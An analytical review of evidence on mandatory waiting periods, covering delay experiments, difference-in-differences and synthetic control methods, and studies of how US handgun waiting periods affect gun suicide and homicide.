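# Mandatory waiting periods and cooling-off rules: what the evidence shows

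## What a mandatory delay is, how it could work and how its effect is measured

A mandatory delay is a rule that puts time between a decision and its final effect. Many governments make people wait before they buy a handgun, divorce, end a pregnancy or undergo sterilisation, and competition authorities make large companies wait before they merge. Consumer law often lets the buyer sign at once but cancel within some days. Supporters of these rules argue that people sometimes act in a state that will soon pass, and that a short pause is a small burden compared with an act that nobody can undo. Opponents reply that most of those who wait had made up their minds long before, so the pause takes their time and money and either changes nothing or stops them for the wrong reason. Both sides can be right about the same law, so its value depends on how many harmful acts the delay stops, how many of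 those happen anyway at a later date or by another route, and how much it burdens everyone else.

### Three designs

A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass between asking for something and getting it, or between announcing an act and doing it. A withdrawal right instead lets a person cancel a contract for some days after signing it, without giving a reason. A review wait is a waiting period that gives a third party time to examine a planned act and decide whether to stop it, as when a competition authority studies a proposed merger.

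A person who does nothing keeps the contract under a right to withdraw afterwards, but may end up without what they wanted under a waiting period, because some rules require a second visit or signature once the time is up. A withdrawal right should therefore probably change fewer outcomes than a wait of the same length. It also burdens buyers less, since those who are sure can use the goods from the first day. But it only makes sense where the act can be reversed, so it can apply to buying a vacuum cleaner but not to firing a gun.

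A review wait can work even if the applicant doesn't change their mind, but the reviewer needs staff, information and the legal power to refuse. Legislators can also combine a review wait with a cooling-off period. A handgun waiting period may both let anger pass and give police time to search the buyer's record. A researcher who finds that such a law works must still find out which of the two caused the effect.

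### Four ways a delay can change what happens

Cooling is the passing of a temporary state, such as anger or despair, during the wait. Handgun waits are the standard example. If a delay works by cooling, people who get through the wait no longer want to do the harmful act. There should then be little substitution, meaning that few people reach the same end by another method, in another place or at a later date, and total harm should fall by about as much as harm through the delayed route. Cooling also implies that most of the benefit comes from the first hours or days of the wait, and that the delay has no effect on people who already have the means.

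Deliberation is a change of mind through thought, advice or new information during the wait. Like cooling, it predicts little substitution, so the two are hard to tell apart in figures on deaths or divorces. Cooling needs only time, whereas deliberation also requires that people already know what they are choosing between. Deliberation should have more effect where the choice is complicated or good advice is available. It will also leave some people more determined than they were before the wait.

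Burden is the travel, expense and lost time involved in complying with the delay. It can stop people who have not changed their minds. If burden drives the result, the effect should be larger for people who are poorer or live farther from the clinic, shop or office, and a rule that requires two trips should have a larger effect than an equally long one that requires a single trip. Substitution should be common among those who can afford it. A fall in the number of acts after a delay law is therefore not, on its own, evidence that anyone changed their mind.

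If a delay works by giving a third party time to review transactions, it should affect only the transactions that are reviewed. For example, if an agency examines only transactions above a certain size, outcomes should change only above that size, and extra days should help only to the extent that the agency uses them.

Researchers often check whether longer waits have larger effects, a pattern called a dose-response. This pattern is reasonable evidence that a law has an effect, but it does little to show which mechanism is responsible, because all four, including burden, can produce it.

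### Laboratory tests

Experiments can hold constant much of what varies between states and years, and three teams have used them to study short delays. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Responders tend to reject very low offers even though this costs them money, and brain-imaging studies associate those rejections with regions linked to anger and disgust. At Maastricht University, 168 students played for 10 euros, half of them in each of two versions. Responders in both versions saw the offer immediately. In one version they answered straight away and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other they filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their answer by about ten minutes.

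Responders accepted none of the 1-euro offers without the delay and 66% with it. For 2-euro offers, acceptance was 16% without the delay and 75% with it. Acceptance of higher offers did not differ significantly. In the version published a year later, Grimm and Mengel (2011) reported that responders accepted under 20% of low offers without the delay and 60 to 80% with it.

This looks more like cooling than deliberation, because the questionnaire kept the responders busy during the wait. Whether the questions concerned favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles or social justice made no detectable difference. However, the percentages are based on few people, because each version had 84 students, of whom 42 were responders, and only some of those received a low offer.

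The experiment also had a side effect relevant to drafting such rules. Proposers knew in advance that the answer would come late, and they made somewhat more offers of 0 or 1 euro (p = 0.06). Given how responders behaved, the most profitable offer fell from 5 euros to 1. A delay that calms someone with a grievance can therefore benefit whoever caused it, and the calmer answer is not obviously the better one. Grimm and Mengel leave open whether the immediate or the delayed decision reveals what people really want.

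Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) tested a longer delay, of 24 hours, in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*. They recruited 1,250 people, mostly students, to play a simplified ultimatum game over the internet, in which the proposer could offer either an even split of ten units or an 8:2 split. Responders answered at once and learned only afterwards that they could revise their answer 24 hours later, so the design is closer to a withdrawal right than to a waiting period. Some pairs played for cash at one euro per unit. Others played for lottery tickets with the same expected value, each with a chance of winning one of six 500-euro prizes, which was a cheap way to imitate high stakes.

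In the cash group, 40 of the 94 responders who faced the 8:2 offer (42.6%) rejected it at first, and 37 (39.4%) rejected it a day later. In the lottery group, 31 of 112 (27.7%) rejected it at first and 23 (20.5%) a day later. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high.

The evidence for that conclusion is rather thin. Nearly as many people switched from rejection to acceptance for cash (9) as for lottery tickets (11). Rejections in the cash group hardly changed mainly because 6 others switched the opposite way, compared with 3 in the lottery group. The fall in rejections in the lottery group is significant at the usual 5% level in the one-sided test the team chose (p = 0.029), but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.057). The switch to accepting lottery tickets also seems to reflect deliberation more than cooling anger. Of the 11 people who switched,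 9 explained that two tickets are better than none, and reported anger did not differ significantly between the cash and lottery groups.

A ten-minute delay before people answered had a far larger effect than a 24-hour delay after they answered. The two experiments can't be compared cleanly, because one took place in a laboratory and the other online, and the Maastricht students rejected far more low offers to begin with. Still, the direction of the difference fits the idea that people dislike reversing a decision. Oechssler and colleagues raise this possibility and therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound.

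The most careful attempt to separate thinking from the mere passage of time comes from Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*. They paid 122 online workers to count zeros in tables of ones and zeros, a dull job that took roughly a minute per table. Each worker divided the tables between two successive one-hour periods, and in most of the choices on offer, putting work off increased the total. At the steepest rate a worker could do 40 tables in the first period or 60 in the second. The session lasted equally long whatever the worker chose, so nobody could go home early by finishing first. The team randomly assigned four conditions:

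- The "immediate" group received the terms and chose straight away.
- The "waiting period" group received the terms, waited an hour, and then chose.
- The "delay control" group waited an hour without the terms, then received them and chose straight away.
- The "commit" group received the terms and chose straight away, but for work that would begin an hour later.

The immediate group put an average of 30.4 tables into the first period. Waiting an hour after receiving the terms raised this by 5.1 tables, or 17% (p = 0.02), and the share of choices that put all the work in the first period rose from 46% to 73%. Waiting an hour without the terms had no significant effect. Choosing in advance added only 1.3 tables, which counts against the explanation that people make more patient plans for the future than for the present.

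The team repeated the study in a laboratory with 72 participants and banned phones and conversation. The wait still raised first-period work by 4.2 tables, or 14%. Those who had waited scored no better on a short test of reflective thinking with questions they had not seen before, so the hour had affected the choice they knew about without making them more careful in general.

In a third study, 258 customers at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, received a coupon worth one bag of flour on the first day it could be used, two on the next, and so on up to five. Of the customers who could redeem it on the spot, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before they could first redeem it. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide, because the first group was already in the shop while the second had to come back in any case.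 Imas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out an effect of that difference.

The delay control group is the useful one for designing a law because it shows that a wait helped only when people knew what they would be choosing. Most of a waiting period may therefore be wasted if it starts before a person has the relevant information. Imas and colleagues attribute their results to deliberation. However, learning the terms could have set off a brief temptation to postpone the work, which then faded during the hour. The comparison between groups does not rule out this explanation, which would be cooling rather than deliberation.

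All of these experiments used small stakes and waits of a day or less. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait must be and whether it becomes less effective with repeated use. They also cite a 2018 article by Andersen, Gneezy, Kajackaite and colleagues which, judging by its title, found that time for reflection did not change behaviour in two other games, one about giving money away and one about cheating. A short delay can therefore change choices, in some settings by a lot, but the percentage change measured with flour coupons cannot be used to predict the effect of a handgun law. None of the three teams studied burden or third-party review. To study those and measure the size of any real-world effect, researchers have to compare places that have the law with places that do not.

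### Measuring the effect of a law

The usual tool is difference-in-differences, a comparison of the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". An invented example shows the arithmetic. State A introduces a waiting period, and yearly deaths of the relevant kind fall from 50 per million people to 44. State B has no such law, and its deaths fall from 40 to 38. A's fall of 6 includes whatever was lowering deaths everywhere, so the researcher subtracts B's fall of 2:

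(44 − 50) − (38 − 40) = −4

The estimated effect is 4 fewer deaths per million. A's higher starting level does not affect this estimate, but the estimate assumes that deaths in A and B would have followed the same trend without the law, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in A without its law, so they can only check whether deaths in the two states moved together in earlier years. If A passed the law because deaths had just jumped, part of the fall might have happened anyway and would be wrongly counted as an effect of the law.

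Sometimes no single state is a good match. Synthetic control then builds one: a weighted mix of unaffected places that tracks the affected place before the rule changed. In the standard version, as Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, describe it, no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Take four invented states, of which only A passes a law, at the start of year 3:

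| Deaths per million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law in year 3) | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| State B | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| State C | 60 | 54 | 53 |
| State D | 90 | 91 | 92 |

Half of B plus half of C gives 50 and 48 in the first two years, which matches A exactly, though neither resembles A on its own. D gets a weight of zero. The same mix gives 47 in year 3, against 42 in the real State A, so the estimated effect is 5 fewer deaths per million. The survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) notes that the weights typically fall on only a few places. It also describes an early use of the method, in which other regions of Spain stood in for the Basque region.

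A good match in the past does not guarantee a good match in the future, especially with only two years of data, as here. The method also leaves room for cherry-picking because the choice of comparison places depends only on past fit, a weakness that *Dynamical systems theory for causal inference with application to synthetic control methods* (2018) identifies. A common check is to run the same procedure on states that passed no law. If gaps of 5 turn up there too, the gap in State A is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

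States rarely pass such laws in the same year, which creates a further problem. The older way to handle this staggered adoption is a "two-way fixed effects" regression, which allows for a different baseline in each state and for shocks that hit all states in a given year, and estimates a single average effect. That average mixes what Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call "clean" and "forbidden" comparisons. A clean comparison sets a state that has just adopted the law against one that has not, while a forbidden comparison uses a state that adopted it earlier as the control, as if the law's effect there had stopped changing.

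Suppose that deaths would stay at 50 per million in two states without a law, and that the law cuts them by 2 in its first year and by 6 in its second. One state adopts it in year 2 and the other in year 3:

| Deaths per million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Late adopter | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Between years 1 and 2, only the early adopter changes, and the comparison correctly gives −2. Between years 2 and 3, deaths fall by 2 in the late adopter and by 4 in the early adopter, where the law's effect is still growing. With the early adopter as the control, the estimate is −2 − (−4) = +2, which wrongly implies that the law increased deaths. The two-way regression averages −2 and +2 and returns zero, even though the law cut deaths in every year it was in force, by 3.3 per million on average. Newer estimators avoid this error by using only states that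 have not yet adopted the law, or never do, as controls.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. The estimate changed sign under a newer estimator in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons. Much of that was noise, and Hull puts the probability that a statistically significant older estimate has the wrong sign at only 0.7 to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to 40 papers from two business journals and found more sign changes, in 18.0 to 25.1% of comparisons.

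Older studies of delay laws are therefore worth rechecking, but their method alone is no reason to discard them. Hull found fewer reversals under one of the two newer estimators where more places had never adopted the policy, so older results are safer for a law that most states never passed than for one that nearly all of them did. The newer methods also give less certain estimates. Their standard errors were on average 9 to 40% larger in Hull's sample, which matters most when the outcome is rare, as suicide and homicide are.

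### When a delay pays for itself

Even a perfect estimate of harm prevented does not settle whether a delay is worth having, since everyone who comes under the rule has to wait. The following accounting formula is this reference's own and comes from none of the works above:

net benefit per act = q·L·s(T)·(1 − r) − c(T)

Here q is the share of acts that are harmful, and L is the loss from each harmful act. A wait of length T stops a share s(T) of the harmful acts, and a share r of those stopped acts recur by substitution. The average cost of the wait per act, including harmless acts, is c(T).

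Suppose one act in 10,000 is harmful and each harmful act causes a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is then $1,000 per act. If the wait stops 30% of the harmful acts (s = 0.3), it prevents $300 of that loss. If a fifth of the stopped acts happen anyway by another route (r = 0.2), the prevented loss falls to $240, so the wait is worthwhile only if it costs less than $240 per act. If r is 0.8, that limit drops to $60.

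Cooling and deliberation increase s and should keep r low. Burden raises c, which has to include the harmless acts that people wanted but gave up, as well as their bus fares and lost wages. A study that counts only deaths by the delayed method measures s alone, so it overstates the law's benefit wherever substitution is common. A study that counts deaths by every method measures s(T)·(1 − r) directly, which is the quantity used in the formula.

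The same arithmetic applies to the length of the wait. If a longer wait would raise s from 0.3 to 0.35 in the example above, it would prevent another $40 of harm per act, so it is worth having only if the extra days cost less than $40 per act. Narrowing the rule can raise the benefit per covered act much more. If the law could exempt nine acts in ten without exempting any harmful ones, q would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the wait would be worth having if it cost less than $2,400 for each act it still covered.

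## Handgun waiting periods and gun suicide

Very few handgun purchases end in suicide, so a handgun waiting period delays every buyer to prevent a small number of deaths. American researchers have tried to measure how many gun suicides the laws prevent and how many people die by another method instead.

### How the US laws work

Most gun purchases from licensed dealers in the United States take minutes, because the federal background-check system gives an immediate answer in nearly 90% of cases (Oliphant, 2022, *Effects of Wisconsin's handgun waiting period repeal on suicide rates*). A waiting period forbids the dealer to hand over the gun until a fixed time has passed, even if the buyer has cleared the check. Wisconsin's lasted 48 hours and covered only handguns. Some other states' waits run to a week or more, and many cover rifles and shotguns as well. Some states exempt buyers who hold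 a licence to carry a gun. Oliphant counts only nine states with a wait in 2022, although 44 had one at some time between 1970 and 2014.

Permit systems can delay a purchase as effectively as waiting periods. Until 2021, Iowa made first-time handgun buyers apply for a permit, which meant a three-day delay. Licensing rules in New York and Massachusetts can also cause substantial delays. Researchers classify such states differently. Oliphant counts Iowa as a state with a delay, whereas Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, count Massachusetts as a state without one. They acknowledge that this choice could make waiting periods look less effective than they are, because some people in the comparison group also have to wait.

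Many of the 44 states had a wait only because Congress imposed one. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, in effect from February 1994, required the local police chief to check every handgun buyer and allowed up to five business days to do so. It exempted states with their own approved checking systems. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025), 23 states and the District of Columbia already had waits in 1992, and the Act affected 21 more states and exempted six. Oliphant puts the number of new waits at 19. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* that Congress could not make local officials carry out the checks, and in November 1998 an instant national check replaced the old system.

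The Brady Act is useful to researchers because state legislators did not choose when it took effect, so a recent jump in one state's suicides cannot explain its timing. But the Act introduced a waiting period and a background check together, so a fall in deaths could have come from either.

### Why a wait could prevent suicides

About 90% of people who attempt suicide with a gun die, according to *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk* (Schleimer, Kagawa and Laqueur, 2021). *Waiting Periods*, a page by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts the figure for all other methods combined at 4%. If a wait led 100 people to attempt suicide by another method instead of with a gun, 4 would die at these rates rather than 90. The law could therefore save lives even if it prevented no attempts, so a fall in total suicides does not prove that the wait gave a crisis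 time to pass. But the 4% is an average. Macapagal's working paper on purchase delays cites older US figures above 60% for two other methods, so the benefit depends heavily on which methods people switch to.

Waiting periods also depend on people using guns soon after buying them, and some do. In a large study of Californians by Studdert and others, cited by Schleimer and colleagues, the risk of gun suicide in the month after a handgun purchase was 100 times the risk among people who had not bought one (95% confidence interval 56 to 180). The risk stayed high for all 12 years of the study. Some of these buyers presumably bought the gun because they were already suicidal, and they are the people a waiting period is meant to help. But California has had a waiting period since 1965, so the buyers who died by suicide in that first month had already waited, and their crisis had lasted longer than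 the wait.

Most gun suicides happen long after the gun was purchased. Schleimer and colleagues traced 902 gun suicides among Californians in two age groups who had legally bought a handgun between 1996 and 2015. The median time from the latest purchase to the death was 1.5 years for those aged 21 to 25 in 1996 and 2.3 years for those aged 50 to 54. A quarter of the younger group died within about four months of that purchase, and a quarter of the older group within about five. A delay of days or weeks could have done little to prevent the other three quarters of the deaths.

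The true share of gun suicides that a waiting period could not prevent is probably even higher, because this sample leaves out people who used a relative's gun or one they had bought before 1996. Oliphant says it is unclear what proportion of guns used in suicides are newly bought. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, found that 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership, which also suggests that guns already in people's homes matter more than those just bought.

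These figures give a rough check on estimates of a waiting period's effect. If a waiting period could prevent at most about a quarter of gun suicides, a law that cuts all gun suicides by 5% must prevent one in five of that quarter, and a law that cuts them by 12% must prevent about half. The share that could be prevented is somewhat higher in a state without a waiting period, because California's figures exclude any deaths its law already prevents.

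### Estimates from many states

In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson, Robinson and Vars (2018) compared changes in states' purchase delays with changes in their death rates from 1990 to 2013. They found substantially fewer gun suicides and no corresponding rise in suicides by other methods, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's release *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*. In later work, Hadah and colleagues report the decline as 2 to 7%, while Oliphant reports it as up to 5%. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the team estimated that about 600 fewer people would die each year if the 32 states without a delay adopted one. The release's figure of "maybe even thousands" is well above that estimate.

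Arnold and Priestley's *Do gun-purchase waiting periods save lives?* (2025) uses county death records from 1991 to 2019 and controls for other state gun laws. Much of the variation in waiting periods in their data comes from the Brady Act. A summary by ICPSR, a social-science data archive, reports that they found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall with waiting periods (*Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, 2026).

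The 2% fall in total suicides already allows for people who die by another method. Guns account for about half of US suicides, so with no substitution a 5% fall in gun suicides would lower the total by about 2.5%. A 2% fall implies that roughly one in five people prevented from gun suicide died another way, or r = 0.2 in the formula from the previous section. That is low, as cooling predicts, but the published figures are rounded, and for that reason alone r could be anywhere between zero and nearly one half.

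Arnold and Priestley also measured each county's distance from the nearest state without a wait, and found that the law had its largest effect in counties at least 50 miles away. This is probably because people near the border can get a gun in the next state, which is substitution by place. That suggests a national or regional wait would prevent more deaths than the same law in scattered states. The pattern also makes it harder to attribute the fall to something else the state did at the same time, because a new mental health programme, for instance, should help people near the border as much as people far from it.

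The evidence is less consistent about which age groups benefit. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, compared age groups under handgun delay laws and found the reduction concentrated among younger people. That fits the idea that young people act more on impulse, and they have also had less time to acquire a gun. But an evaluation of the Brady Act that Oliphant cites found a 6% fall in gun suicides among older people, and Hadah and colleagues also report their largest effect in that group. Part of the disagreement may be noise. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, warn that suicide is so rare that many policy studies have too little statistical power, especially when they split the population into groups.

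Other estimates vary more widely. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, whose main subject was homicide, also found fewer suicides, but the size and significance of that result depended on the model they used. At the high end, a 2026 article in *JAMA Network Open* associates waiting periods with 13% fewer gun suicides, as Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports. The same analysis associates handgun permits with a 7% reduction and concealed-carry licences with a 9% reduction. Separating the effects of laws that states pass together is hard, and the scarcity of data on any one law, which RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes, makes it harder.

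### Wisconsin's repeal in 2015

Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour handgun waiting period in June 2015 and changed no other gun law around that time, so the repeal is a cleaner test than most. Oliphant compared Wisconsin with a synthetic control, a weighted average of states that kept a delay (55% Minnesota, 24% Iowa and 21% Illinois). Wisconsin already had more handgun suicides than these states, so he measured each state's rate as a deviation from its own average before the repeal. After the repeal, Wisconsin's handgun suicide rate rose by 1.14 per 100,000 people a year relative to the synthetic control, an increase of 30%, or about 66 deaths a year.

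The effect on all gun suicides was much smaller, at 0.45 per 100,000, or 26 deaths a year (6.5%). Subtracting one estimate from the other suggests that about 40 of the 66 extra handgun deaths would otherwise have involved a rifle, a shotgun or a gun of unrecorded type, though this is only approximate because the two estimates use different comparison states. The old law let people buy a rifle without delay, so some of this could be real substitution between guns. The 6.5% figure is therefore the better measure of the repeal's effect, but Oliphant gives no estimate for suicides by all methods.

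Neither result is secure. When he repeated the analysis as if each comparison state had repealed its law instead of Wisconsin, none showed a change in handgun suicides as large as Wisconsin's. But with only five states in the test, Wisconsin would rank first by chance one time in five. For all gun suicides, the equivalent probability was three in eight. A separate difference-in-differences comparison with Minnesota alone gave a rise in handgun suicides of 0.95 per 100,000 (p = 0.03).

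Death records also often omit the type of gun. Officials left it unspecified in 6% of Wisconsin's gun suicides, 54% of Minnesota's and 76% of Illinois's. A count of handgun suicides in Minnesota or Illinois therefore misses a large part of the total, and a change in how often officials recorded the type of gun would look like a change in handgun suicides.

Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, re-examined the repeal with monthly data and a different method. He objects that the standard method compares Wisconsin with a weighted average of other states, which cannot exceed the highest rate among them. Wisconsin had the highest handgun suicide rate of the nine states in 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, so no weighted average of the others could match it in those months. Its rate had also been rising relative to theirs. Powell therefore built synthetic controls for the other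 states as well, and some of these controls include Wisconsin. For example, if Wisconsin makes up half of Iowa's synthetic control and the repeal raises Wisconsin's rate by 0.1, the synthetic Iowa's rate rises by 0.05 while the real Iowa's does not. Dividing that gap by one half recovers the 0.1 effect.

Powell estimates an increase of 0.11 handgun suicides per 100,000 people a month, again about 30% (p = 0.046). This agrees closely with Oliphant's figure, but it relies on the same handgun codes and does not cover other guns. In Powell's results table, 54% of the estimate comes from Indiana and Mississippi, but neither is among his eight listed comparison states, and he does not explain the discrepancy. They may be mislabelled entries for Illinois and Minnesota, which would occupy the same places in alphabetical order. If so, much of the estimate comes from the two states with the least complete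 records.

### The 2026 estimate of a 12% fall

Hadah and colleagues, who have the longest run of data, compared counties in ten states that adopted a waiting period with counties in 13 states that never did, from 1959 to 2019. They used only the years without a law to estimate each county's usual suicide rate and the shocks common to all counties in each year. They added the two to predict the rate without the law, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. This method avoids using counties that already had a law as controls for counties that adopted one later, a problem in older regressions. Gun suicides were 0.92 per 100,000 lower than predicted, a fall of 12%. In a second sample, they compared eight states that repealed a waiting period with six that kept one.

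| Group | Gun suicides after adoption | Other suicides after adoption | Gun suicides after repeal | Other suicides after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −12% | +0.6% | +4.5% | +12.6% |
| Men | −11% | fell | +4.6% | +12.8% |
| Aged 55 and over | −40% (p = 0.18) | fell | −5.1% | +15.5% |
| White people | −37% | fell | +2.8% | +13.3% |

The main result passes several checks. Other modern estimators produce similar estimates, a test that sets the adoption date five years too early finds no effect, and deaths from causes other than suicide do not change systematically. But the other results in the table are hard to believe.

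The 37% fall among white people corresponds to 14.4 deaths per 100,000. Even if white people made up only half of the population, that would lower the overall rate by 7.2, but the team's overall estimate is 0.92. The average gun suicide rate for everyone in the adopting counties was 7.6. For people aged 55 and over, the claimed fall is 25 per 100,000, which is more than that group's average rate of 18.6 in those counties over the whole period.

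A likely cause is that the team's average weights every county equally, regardless of population. In a county with 100 older residents, a single death produces a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. Rates for the older group have a standard deviation of 221 around a mean of 25, so a few tiny counties can shift the average substantially.

Hadah and colleagues accept that these magnitudes need scrutiny. They suggest that the method may have predicted the missing outcomes from too few comparison states, and they advise readers to rely only on the direction and ranking of the subgroup effects. But even the ranking is doubtful, because White Americans are more likely to own a gun already, so a waiting period should affect them less. They respond that a person in crisis may be buying an additional gun, which is possible, but someone who already owns a gun can use it without waiting.

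They also report a dose-response relationship, in which each extra day of waiting is associated with 0.063 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people overall (significant only at the 10% level), 4.1 fewer among white people and 5.6 fewer among people aged 55 and over. The average rates for those two groups are 16 and 25 in the full sample, so the estimates imply that a five-day wait would push both below zero, which is impossible. This analysis uses the older two-way regression, and they call it suggestive.

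A more serious problem is that suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, nearly three times the percentage rise in gun suicides. A repeal makes guns easier to get, so suicides by other methods should stay level or fall as some people switch to guns. Something else apparently raised suicides in the states that repealed their waits, compared with the states that kept them. If it raised gun suicides by the same 12.6%, the repeal itself would have reduced them by about 8 percentage points. That is not a real estimate of the repeal's effect, but it shows that the study design has not isolated that effect.

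The team offers three explanations for the fall in suicides by other methods after adoption. States may have expanded mental health care or passed other protective laws at the same time, and the team concedes that the 12% would then partly measure those changes. A waiting period may also signal public concern about suicide and encourage people to seek help. Or some people who end up using another method may first try to buy a gun, so that the delay interrupts the whole crisis. This last explanation could account for a small fall after adoption, but it does not explain why a repeal would raise other suicides by a larger percentage than gun suicides.

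The results depend on the choice of method and sample. An earlier version of the paper, Hadah and Compta (2025), used a different estimator and a different set of repealing states. It found that gun suicides fell by 0.47 per 100,000, about 7%, after adoption, but the change was not statistically significant. Other suicides rose by 0.40 per 100,000 (p = 0.135), which would offset most of that decrease. After repeal, both gun suicides and other suicides fell, though not significantly, whereas both rise in the 2026 version.

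The 2026 paper estimates that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 gun suicides a year, a benefit valued at $41 billion using $13.7 million per life. The 3,000 figure appears to come from applying 0.92 per 100,000 to the whole US population of roughly 330 million. Most Americans live in states without a waiting period, so at best the figure describes the effect of a national law, not of existing laws. The 12% estimate is weak evidence for an effect larger than the 2 to 7% in earlier work.

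### RAND's rating and the size of the benefit

RAND has reviewed this research in five editions of *The Science of Gun Policy*. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) announced "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. The fifth edition, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. We Are The Mighty, a site for military readers, reports that this edition rates the evidence for waiting periods as moderate. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, attacks the review and its funding in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, which lists reductions in both homicides and suicides among the review's findings. Hadah and colleagues refer readers to a "comprehensive review" by Woods (2026), *Effects of Waiting Periods on Suicide*, but it is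 part of the same RAND project and not an independent assessment.

"Moderate" is RAND's second-highest rating (*Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). In the 2020 edition, it required at least two supporting studies and none that contradicted them, according to The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers guns. The rating therefore reflects how well studies agree, not how large the effect is. Agreement is also weaker evidence here than it would be among independent experiments, because most of these studies use the same death records and many of the same changes in law. If something other than the wait lowered suicides in the Brady states after 1994, several of the studies would wrongly attribute that drop to the wait.

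This evidence most reasonably suggests that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5%, with little substitution. That estimate fits the limit suggested by the California purchase records and is close to what Arnold and Priestley found, using a test whose results ordinary confounders are unlikely to produce. Even a 5% reduction would justify a high cost. Edwards and colleagues expected to prevent 600 deaths a year, a benefit worth $8.2 billion at $13.7 million per life. If people in those 32 states bought 10 million handguns a year (an invented round number), the wait would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $820 per purchase.

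For most buyers, a few days' delay and a second trip to the shop cost far less than that. The main uncertainty about the downsides of waiting periods is how often people who urgently need a gun for protection come to harm during the wait. In 2020, RAND described the evidence on defensive gun use as far less robust, and the suicide estimates above don't include such cases.

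## Handgun waiting periods, gun homicide and the courts

The evidence that waiting periods prevent murders is less consistent than the evidence that they prevent suicides, and the size of any effect is uncertain. Gun owners have also challenged waiting periods in court, where judges apply a legal test under which the number of lives a law saves matters little.

### The estimate of 17% fewer gun homicides

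The best-known estimate comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They searched state statutes for every change in waiting periods between 1970 and 2014, then compared the change in gun deaths in those states with the change elsewhere. They counted a state as having a wait if it imposed any mandatory delay on handgun purchases, or if it required a permit for purchases from both dealers and private sellers. Their estimates come from a two-way fixed effects regression:

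log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β·wait + γ·background check + controls

The variables "wait" and "background check" equal 1 in years when a state has the corresponding law and 0 otherwise. The controls include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. For gun homicides, β is −0.186. Since e^−0.186 is 0.83, a waiting period is associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is a reduction of roughly 5% to 28%.

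The second test covers only 1990 to 1998, when the Brady Act imposed waits on 19 states that had not chosen them. It also shows a 17% fall. The table converts the team's main coefficients into percentages.

| Test | Gun homicides | Other homicides | Gun suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2014, with controls | −17% | −3% (not significant) | −7% | −1% (not significant) |
| The same, with a separate trend for each state | −12% | −3% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | +5% (p < 0.10) |
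| 1990–1998, Brady Act waits | −17% | −7% (not significant) | −6% | +2% (not significant) |

When the team adds a separate straight-line trend for each state, the fall in gun suicides almost disappears and suicides by other methods rise. This is evidence against the low substitution that other studies found, though such trends can also absorb part of a real effect that builds up slowly. The homicide result is more robust. The estimated reduction shrinks to 12% with state trends, stays close to 17% with controls for handgun permits and concealed-carry laws, and persists whichever state the team leaves out.

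Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods prevent about 750 gun homicides a year in the District of Columbia and the 16 states that had them in 2014, and that the other 34 states could prevent 910 more by adopting one. Both figures follow from the 17% reduction. In states without a waiting period, adopting one would prevent 17% of the actual number of gun homicides, so 910 implies about 5,350 killings a year. In states with one, gun homicides are already 17% lower than they would otherwise be, so the number prevented is 17/83, or about 20%, of the actual number, and 750 implies about 3,660 killings a year.

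If the estimate of 910 homicides prevented is right, waiting periods would prevent more homicides than suicides in the states that lack them, since Edwards and colleagues estimate that they would prevent about 600 suicides. But the low end of the confidence interval for homicides is about 250.

The 17% estimate may also be too high. Gun homicides were already about 7% lower in the year before a waiting period began than three or more years before. That difference is not statistically significant, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only after adoption. But the difference is about two fifths of the eventual fall, and violence may already have been declining in those states for other reasons.

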